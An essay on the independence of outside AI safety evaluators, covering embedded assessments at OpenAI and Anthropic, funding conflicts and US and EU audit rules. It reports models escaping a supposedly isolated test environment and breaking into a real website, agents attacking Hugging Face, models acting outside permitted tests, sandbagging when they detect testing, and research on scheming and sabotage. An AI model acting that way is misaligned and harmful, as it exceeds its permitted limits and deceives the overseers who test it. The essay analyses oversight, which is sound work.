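In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the public internet while Irregular was testing them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had misconfigured the environment, and a model broke into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Irregular reported the failure to OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI published an account on 4 August. By then Irregular had paused the tests and started repairs, and the owners of the affected systems had received warnings. It also reported related incidents involving other developers'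 models in the same environment.

Irregular was investigating an incident that its own error had helped cause, and OpenAI relied on that investigation in its public account. Both companies had a commercial reason to prefer a badly configured test, rather than a model that is difficult to contain, as the main explanation. The test may well be the correct explanation, but the finding would have been more convincing from an investigator with no contract with either company, particularly because Irregular's audit was unfinished when OpenAI published.

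Ownership does not explain the failure well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no shareholders, found a comparable problem in its own tests at almost the same time. It identified 19 cases in which models acted outside the permitted test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A public body and a private company had both underestimated what the models would do, and they both reported the activity to the developer.

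### How selective publication misleads

Suppose an evaluator runs ten equally important tests on a new model, which passes seven and fails three. If the developer allows only the favourable results to be published, every published result is accurate, but the pass rate appears to be 100% instead of 70%.

The effect on a careful reader can be even larger. Such a reader might start out thinking the model is equally likely to be reliable, failing 5% of such tests, or risky, failing 30%, and then update this estimate after seeing the results.

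| What the reader sees (illustrative) | Chance that the model is reliable |
|---|---|
| No results | 50% |
| Seven passes, with no mention of other tests | 89% |
| All ten results | 4% |

If a report includes the seven tests a model passed but omits the three it failed, a reader can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A reliable model that passes each test 95% of the time has a 70% chance of passing seven in a row (0.95⁷), while a risky one that passes each test 70% of the time has only an 8% chance (0.70⁷). The reader therefore concludes that the model is probably reliable, but the three failures would have reversed that conclusion. More expertise would not help, because the reader's reasoning is already sound. A list of all ten planned tests would help, because the reader could then see that three results were missing.

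Contracts can produce this pattern even if nobody decides to hide bad news. OpenAI has published excerpts from its assessors' contracts, under which any work an assessor produces using an unreleased model, including early versions, is confidential. If an evaluator finds three flaws in an early version and OpenAI fixes them before launch, the evaluator may need permission to mention them. Without it, the public sees only the tests of the final version and doesn't learn that OpenAI's own checks had missed the flaws.

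METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had the right to review and approve the report (METR, 2026). In return, OpenAI had given METR the model's unedited written reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. Protecting trade secrets can justify a legal review, but a communications team's usual job is to protect the company's reputation.

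The clearest evidence that dependence on access affects an evaluator's work comes from METR itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first offered two days, which became six over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps.

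OpenAI owned no part of METR or Redwood. The two organisations changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that some of their decisions about what to include were influenced by a worry that developers might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident if the report was too unwelcome.

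### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The four assessments OpenAI announced on 16 November give evaluators more access than they had before, but less than Altman promised. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Group | Organisation and funding | Subject at OpenAI | Payment from OpenAI | Publication |
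|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, formerly a nonprofit | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Terms not reported | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | Company with venture investors | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Terms not reported | Some findings |
| METR | Nonprofit funded by donations | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None for evaluations, under METR's general policy | Findings, with possible redactions |
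| Transluce | Nonprofit funded by donations | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Report without results on internal-only models |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests do not provoke this behaviour, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query intermediate versions of models and see training records, including the rewards models received.

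OpenAI may withhold information because of security, trade secrets or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, but unfavourable information can also qualify for withholding on the permitted grounds. If Apollo found that certain training data had taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could fairly call the data a trade secret, and readers would get Apollo's conclusion without the evidence for it. Apollo may at least explain how redactions affect what readers can conclude.

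OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can propose others. The researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with anyone else who contacts them, Boise State Public Radio reported. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

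METR can set its own priorities within the training run it studies. The run uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI chose the run, but picking the largest one is fairly objective and harder to abuse than choosing freely among many. The work covers less than METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have yet to settle its scope.

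Critics think these limits undermine the programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. The commentator thezvi noted that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though he considers such checks the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

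The recent dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees, whether or not it was justified, may also discourage others from telling assessors when they disagree with the company's account of a risk. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the employees for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

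### Anthropic's evaluators

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. He had promised that they could publish without editorial control, but as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express about the negotiations. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

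On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms with METR, which are more open than OpenAI's. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic has no veto over their findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the removed material.

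METR works with both companies and, under its general policy, doesn't charge either for evaluations, so differences in funding can't explain its wider access at Anthropic. To limit leaks, METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This separation is one way to handle an evaluator that tests rivals, but it also prevents the team from asking those colleagues for advice about what it has seen.

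Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and don't need approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Limiting an unfamiliar evaluator's access at first is sensible, but an evaluator hoping for more freedom must first produce a review that Anthropic can block.

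Fees are a more obvious problem in another of Anthropic's partnerships. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty is one of Anthropic's evaluators. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government money would be better.

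*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. If Anthropic invested $1 billion and all of it went to Accenture, Accenture would receive an average of $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture as a whole would not depend on that income, although Faculty might.

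Accenture has a larger interest in Claude's success through its main business. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude and help customers adopt it. Accenture could lose consulting work if a report led businesses to avoid Claude. This tie involves no shares and would remain if someone else paid for the evaluations.

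Anthropic is in early discussions with another possible evaluator, Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy. Nvidia committed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If the purchase and an evaluation agreement both go ahead, one of Anthropic's investors will end up owning one of its evaluators. Hugging Face could then meet Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity in the company, even though its parent's stake would conflict with the purpose of that rule.

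### The case for close ties

Keeping a distance from developers limits what evaluators can examine, because an outsider with no access can test only what the public can use. For example, a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly. Its answers would look like those of a weaker model, but its written reasoning might reveal the deception. OpenAI has given some assessors access to its models' reasoning so that they can check for this. An independent group that refused all cooperation with developers would not see this reasoning for most private models.

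Some experiments are too large for outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, it tried to find out how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods instead. It adopted some of their recommendations, changed the retraining procedure, and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review gave outsiders influence over the test that they could not have had without OpenAI's cooperation, but they still relied on OpenAI to run it.

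Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. A developer, like a bank, knows far more about its own risks than outsiders do. However, a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot end their work if it dislikes their conclusions.

Supporters of close ties also point out that an evaluator's reputation is valuable. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from each of five developers and finds a serious flaw in one developer's model. If publishing the flaw brings a 50% chance of losing that customer, the expected cost is $1 million a year. If the evaluator hides the flaw and someone exposes it, all five customers may leave, at a cost of $10 million a year. Hiding the flaw would then cost more on average than publishing it whenever the chance of exposure is above 10%.

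This protection is weaker if one customer dominates. If a single developer supplies $8 million of the evaluator's $10 million, the same 50% chance of losing that support is an expected loss of $4 million, so the evaluator gains by hiding the flaw unless the chance of exposure is above 40%. The calculation is the same whether the support is fees, free computing or a grant.

Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings or refuse to give reassurance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models, and notes that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained at the time that the model often recognised it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much without further experiments. Anthropic published this even though an inconclusive result is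 less useful for marketing than a clean one.

In other industries, the need to protect a good reputation has not always kept evaluators independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. The firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing one client, but the partners who handled the account depended on it much more than the firm did. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounting fraud became public.

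Embedded teams could face the same problem, since a researcher who spends months with one developer may value that relationship more than her employer does. An evaluator who leaves out a flaw is more likely to be caught if the model is released, because other researchers can retest it. They can't retest a model that the developer uses only internally, so an evaluator's reputation offers the least protection there.

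## Rules and alternatives that could protect independent research

Where an evaluator's reputation offers little protection, legal rules may have to provide more. The oldest rules on corporate stakes are in competition law. They protect competition between companies and do not test whether a safety report is honest.

### Shared directors, small stakes and hiring deals

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US law of 1914, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies at once. In 2026 it applies only if each company has more than about $54 million in capital and retained profits, and it exempts pairs in which either company's competing sales are below about $5.4 million. Many evaluation start-ups are too small for the rule to apply, and larger ones are usually not covered either, because an evaluator and a developer sell different things. The rule covers directors and officers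 but not board observers, who see the same papers.

US law also requires buyers to notify the authorities of large deals and wait before completing them. In 2026 the threshold is $133.9 million. A developer could buy 5% of a $200 million evaluation company for $10 million, or a whole company for $100 million, without giving notice. Above the threshold, investors can buy up to 10% of a company without notice if they have no plans to influence it.

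The duty to notify the authorities covers voting shares. Meta's stake in Scale AI carried no votes, so even that very large deal could go ahead without the automatic review. The authorities may investigate a deal of any size, but only if they know about it.

A developer can also hire a start-up's staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of the AI company Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. US merger notification rules cover purchases of shares and assets, so a deal made up of job offers and a non-exclusive licence can fall outside them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business, which let it review the deal as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission stopped looking at the deal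 after the member states that had asked it to do so withdrew their requests.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic shows how size limits can prevent a review. The CMA concluded in September 2024 that it had no power to investigate Amazon's $4 billion investment because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not have a combined share of at least 25% of any UK market. Meeting either test would have been enough. Parliament has since added a test that can apply to a large buyer even if the other company has few sales, but the CMA still has to show that the investor gained at least material influence over the company.

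Even a full review might not protect independent research. If a developer buys one of ten similar evaluation companies, the authority would probably approve the deal because customers could still choose among the other nine. But the acquired company could no longer report independently on its new owner.

### What the auditors of company accounts may not do

The rules for accountants deal with this conflict more directly. Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X covers accountants who audit companies that file accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the rule. Under the rule, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the accountant's ability to judge the client impartially.

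The rule then lists specific ties that disqualify an auditor. An accounting firm cannot own shares in a company it audits. The firm also loses its independence if the client has, or has agreed to acquire, any direct investment in it, even 0.1%. The client's directors and officers may each personally own up to 5% of the firm's shares.

If the same rule covered AI evaluations, Anthropic's stake of less than 1% would stop Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic's models. An evaluation company would also lose its independence on the day it signed an agreement to be sold to the developer, even if the sale closed six months later. Informal talks about a sale would not trigger this provision, but they might cause the company to fail the general test.

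Rule 2-01 also restricts auditors' work and careers. Accountants can't design a client's financial systems and then audit them, and they can't accept a fee that depends on the result. A lead audit partner must rotate off after five years. If someone from the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client, the firm usually has to wait at least a year before auditing that client again.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central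 pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are hired and paid can change what they report. It can't show which part of the change mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. Repeat measurements would also be harder in AI. A technician can return to a chimney in an afternoon, but repeating a month of tests on an unreleased model would take another skilled team and the developer's permission.

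### Illinois: a ban on financial interests

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028 and covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models above a set amount of computing. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including its own published safety framework.

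The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

The act does not define "financial interest", which could matter for the funds described earlier. A start-up might have money from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo supplies, but none directly from Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would let this start-up audit Anthropic, because neither company owns part of the other. It would also let an auditor audit a developer when both have the same large investor. A court could read the phrase more broadly, especially if the developer held its shares in the auditor through a subsidiary.

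Auditors can see unredacted material, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and limit their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe its reasons as far as it safely can. The state also gets a redacted copy, and the act gives officials no explicit right to demand the full one. Officials could therefore struggle to tell whether a developer had removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

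Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, these penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue. The law firm also expects a shortage of auditors, since accountants may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. A stricter ownership rule could worsen this shortage, because many people who know how to test these models work for companies with ties to developers.

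### California: a register and an optional designation

California passed two related laws in September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only those on the register may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law.

The independence rules for auditors in *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) resemble those for accountants. An auditor must refuse the work if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as a tie. The auditor also can't review a system it materially designed, developed or operated for the client. People who worked for the client on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit team.

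An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could still start discussing a job within days of signing a favourable report, so she might have a reason to please the client even if she doesn't mention a job during the audit.

The audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access. This would help counter the selective publication described in the previous section, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client and doesn't require the client to publish it.

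Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the state's attorney general.

SB 813, the other law, requires a state agency to choose "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by 2028. Under the version in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the criteria must at least cover whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and has no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The applicant may accept payment at market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the result. Once chosen, it must report any funding changes that affect its independence each year.

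The software industry group BSA objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications. The criticism also applies to ownership, because the law does not ban shareholdings outright and lets the agency decide how much weight to give them. The agency could adopt a rule as strict as the one for accountants, or accept an investor with 10% of the shares if the organisation had a good conflict policy.

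Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. Earlier drafts of the law offered a large reward for doing so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have had a legal defence or, in a later draft, a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not decisive. This gives developers less reason to use the system than the earlier drafts did, but also less reason to look for an organisation that certifies everyone.

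### The EU code: no dependence on the developer

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, have to show compliance another way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. California's SB 813 uses very similar wording but leaves out "financial", which is consistent with the bill allowing payment.

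The code gives no figure for financial dependence. An evaluator with $10 million in revenue would hardly depend on a developer that supplied $300,000 of it, but clearly would if the developer supplied $6 million. Companies have to judge the cases in between for themselves. EU rules for the auditors of listed companies and banks are more precise. When one client has supplied over 15% of an auditor's fees for three years in a row, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it.

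Operational dependence is harder still, because every evaluator of an unreleased model needs the developer to provide it, and a very strict reading would disqualify all of them. It would be more useful to consider whether the developer can also end the evaluator's other work, for instance by withdrawing free computing that the evaluator uses for all its projects.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code must use outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The think tank interface had proposed a narrower exemption, available only after a four-week search, and wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators. Accreditation would at least give developers a list of candidates, making it harder for them to claim that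 nobody suitable was available.

### How the four texts compare

| Tie between evaluator and developer | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No outright ban; the agency considers it | Disqualifies if likely to impair independence | Any financial interest in either direction disqualifies | Disqualifies if it creates dependence or control |
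| Past fees | Allowed at market rates if not tied to results | Reasonable audit fees allowed; auditors can't review their own work | Allowed if not tied to results | Disqualify if they create financial dependence |
| Future employment | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; allowed afterwards | No specific rule, but the report must list staff conflicts | No specific rule |
| Pending acquisition | No specific rule | Not named, but probably a disqualifying business tie | Not named; a signed deal may be a financial interest | Not named; depends on control or dependence |

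None of the four mentions pending acquisitions, although the accountants' rule has covered them for years. Adding "or has agreed to acquire" would settle the clearest cases.

The rules may also give little protection to a developer that competes with its auditor's investor. Illinois's rule covers only ties between the developer and its auditor, so Scale AI could audit OpenAI even though Meta owns almost half of Scale. The EU code has the same gap because Scale doesn't depend on OpenAI. AB 1405 could cover this case because it applies to any interest that would impair the auditor's objectivity, including one that involves a third company.

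The two state laws with firm bans, AB 1405 and SB 315, cover audits of whether a company follows its rules and controls. They don't cover tests of what a new model can do, such as whether it can write malware, so a developer could still buy those tests from a company it partly owns. Illinois requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require those evaluators to be independent. This is probably the largest gap in the American laws for the companies discussed in the earlier sections.

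More rules are likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step and that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes a promise to use outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Promises by evaluators and developers

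Until these laws take effect, most protection comes from private policies and contracts. METR and Transluce rely on donations instead of developers' fees, so they don't have to fear losing a paying customer. METR received about $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. But both organisations still get part of what they need from developers. METR, for example, has accepted free model access and computing credits.

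Many evaluators disclose such support in their reports. Disclosure is easy, but an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives a reason not to rely on it. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the participants did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Unlike these advisers, professional evaluators have reputations to lose, but readers of a safety report would probably find it just as hard to correct for a conflict of interest.

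A guaranteed right to publish is more useful, particularly if the evaluator publishes its list of tests before running them. Medicine offers some evidence. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. After that, researchers had to register their outcomes in advance, and only two of 25 trials (8%) found one. Better ordinary care may explain part of the fall, because a new treatment has to outperform the care patients already receive, but the size of the fall suggests that researchers had often chosen which outcomes to emphasise after seeing the results.

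Before receiving the model, an evaluator could do the same by giving its test plan to a neutral body. If the questions have to stay secret, the plan could list only the subject and number of tests. The developer could still redact results but could not hide that the tests existed.

A developer that owns shares in a start-up can separate its venture arm from its product teams. A good agreement would name the people who may see the start-up's papers and require the developer to store those papers where product staff can't open them and log who reads them. Outsiders usually can't tell how information moves inside the investor, as the FTC study found with much larger investments, so someone independent needs to check that the developer follows the agreement.

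Investment banks offer a test of separating research from commercial interests. Their analysts had recommended shares in companies that paid the same banks for other services, and in 2003 ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and keep the two activities apart. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that afterwards analysts whose banks had ties to a company were no longer more likely to give it an optimistic recommendation, but were still reluctant to give a pessimistic one. For AI evaluations this would be only half a success, since the public most needs to hear the bad news. The banks were also bound by a legal settlement, which is much stronger than a start-up's side letter.

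### Funding without corporate shares

Grants let researchers work without giving anyone part of their organisation. Three sources show the main possibilities.

| Source | Amount | Who selects projects | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million at launch in 2023 | The Frontier Model Forum, which has managed the fund directly since 2025 | Developers supply much of the money and belong to the Forum |
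| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | £15 million at launch in 2025, later about £27 million | The institute, with expert advisers | Government priorities and some corporate donors |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research | $40 million | The foundation's staff | A small number of wealthy donors |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and paid for the AI Safety Fund together with several philanthropists. Pooling the money weakens each company's influence, because a researcher who criticises one developer still has support from the others. Pooling doesn't help if the findings embarrass all of them. A study showing that every leading model can hide its intentions from testers might be very valuable and still get little support from the fund's backers.

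The UK institute is a public body that acts as an intermediary between companies and researchers. Its grants under the Alignment Project usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first supporters, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million, but the institute chooses the projects. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that companies decide whether to contribute, so a company that disliked the results could give nothing next time. Researchers also depend on the government, which might prefer work on national security to work on topics such as unfair treatment of job applicants.

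Philanthropic donors can also have financial ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the donors to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), invested in the same round. Neither investment shows that the donor has favoured Anthropic in his grants. A foundation could still publish its donors' holdings and let staff with no stake in the outcome choose among proposals to study companies in which those donors have invested.

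The sums are also small. The AI Safety Fund's first $10 million is less than 5% of the $207 million that Goodfire has raised from investors. Grants can pay for a university team or a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, but they are unlikely to replace venture capital for a company that needs large amounts of computing and sells software to many customers. Grants also can't give researchers access to a private model, whereas the Illinois law gives auditors a right to the material they need.

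A state could combine the two. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, according to Latham & Watkins. It could collect the auditors' pay in the same way and randomly assign each developer an auditor from a list of qualified ones. An auditor's chance of getting more work would no longer depend on whether the developer liked the last report. No US state has adopted this system for AI.

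### The rules in three situations

The table applies each rule to Goodfire's work inside OpenAI, to Scale AI after Meta's investment, and to a testing company wholly owned by the developer it tests. Rule 2-01 doesn't cover AI evaluations, so its row shows what would happen if it did. The rows for the last four rules show whether the company could serve as an independent auditor or evaluator of the developer named at the top. These rules would not stop it from doing other paid tests for that developer.

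| Rule | Goodfire and OpenAI | Scale AI and Meta | Tester owned by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on shared directors | No shared director known | Alexandr Wang has roles at both, but the ban applies only if the companies compete | Unlikely to apply, since the two don't compete |
| US merger notification | No purchase of shares, so no notice | Nonvoting shares don't trigger notice | Notice only if the purchase was large enough |
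| Rule 2-01, if it applied | No ownership problem known, but Goodfire would be reviewing work it helped with | Not independent | Not independent |
| SB 813 | Fees allowed; daily work inside OpenAI might count as operational dependence | Agency would decide; a 49% stake should weigh heavily | Should fail because of management dependence |
| AB 1405 | Could not audit systems it materially helped to develop or operate | Almost certainly disqualified | Disqualified |
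| SB 315 | Passes the ownership test if neither has a financial interest in the other | Disqualified | Disqualified |
| EU code | Depends on how much Goodfire relies on OpenAI | Probably not independent; Meta has not signed the code | Not independent |
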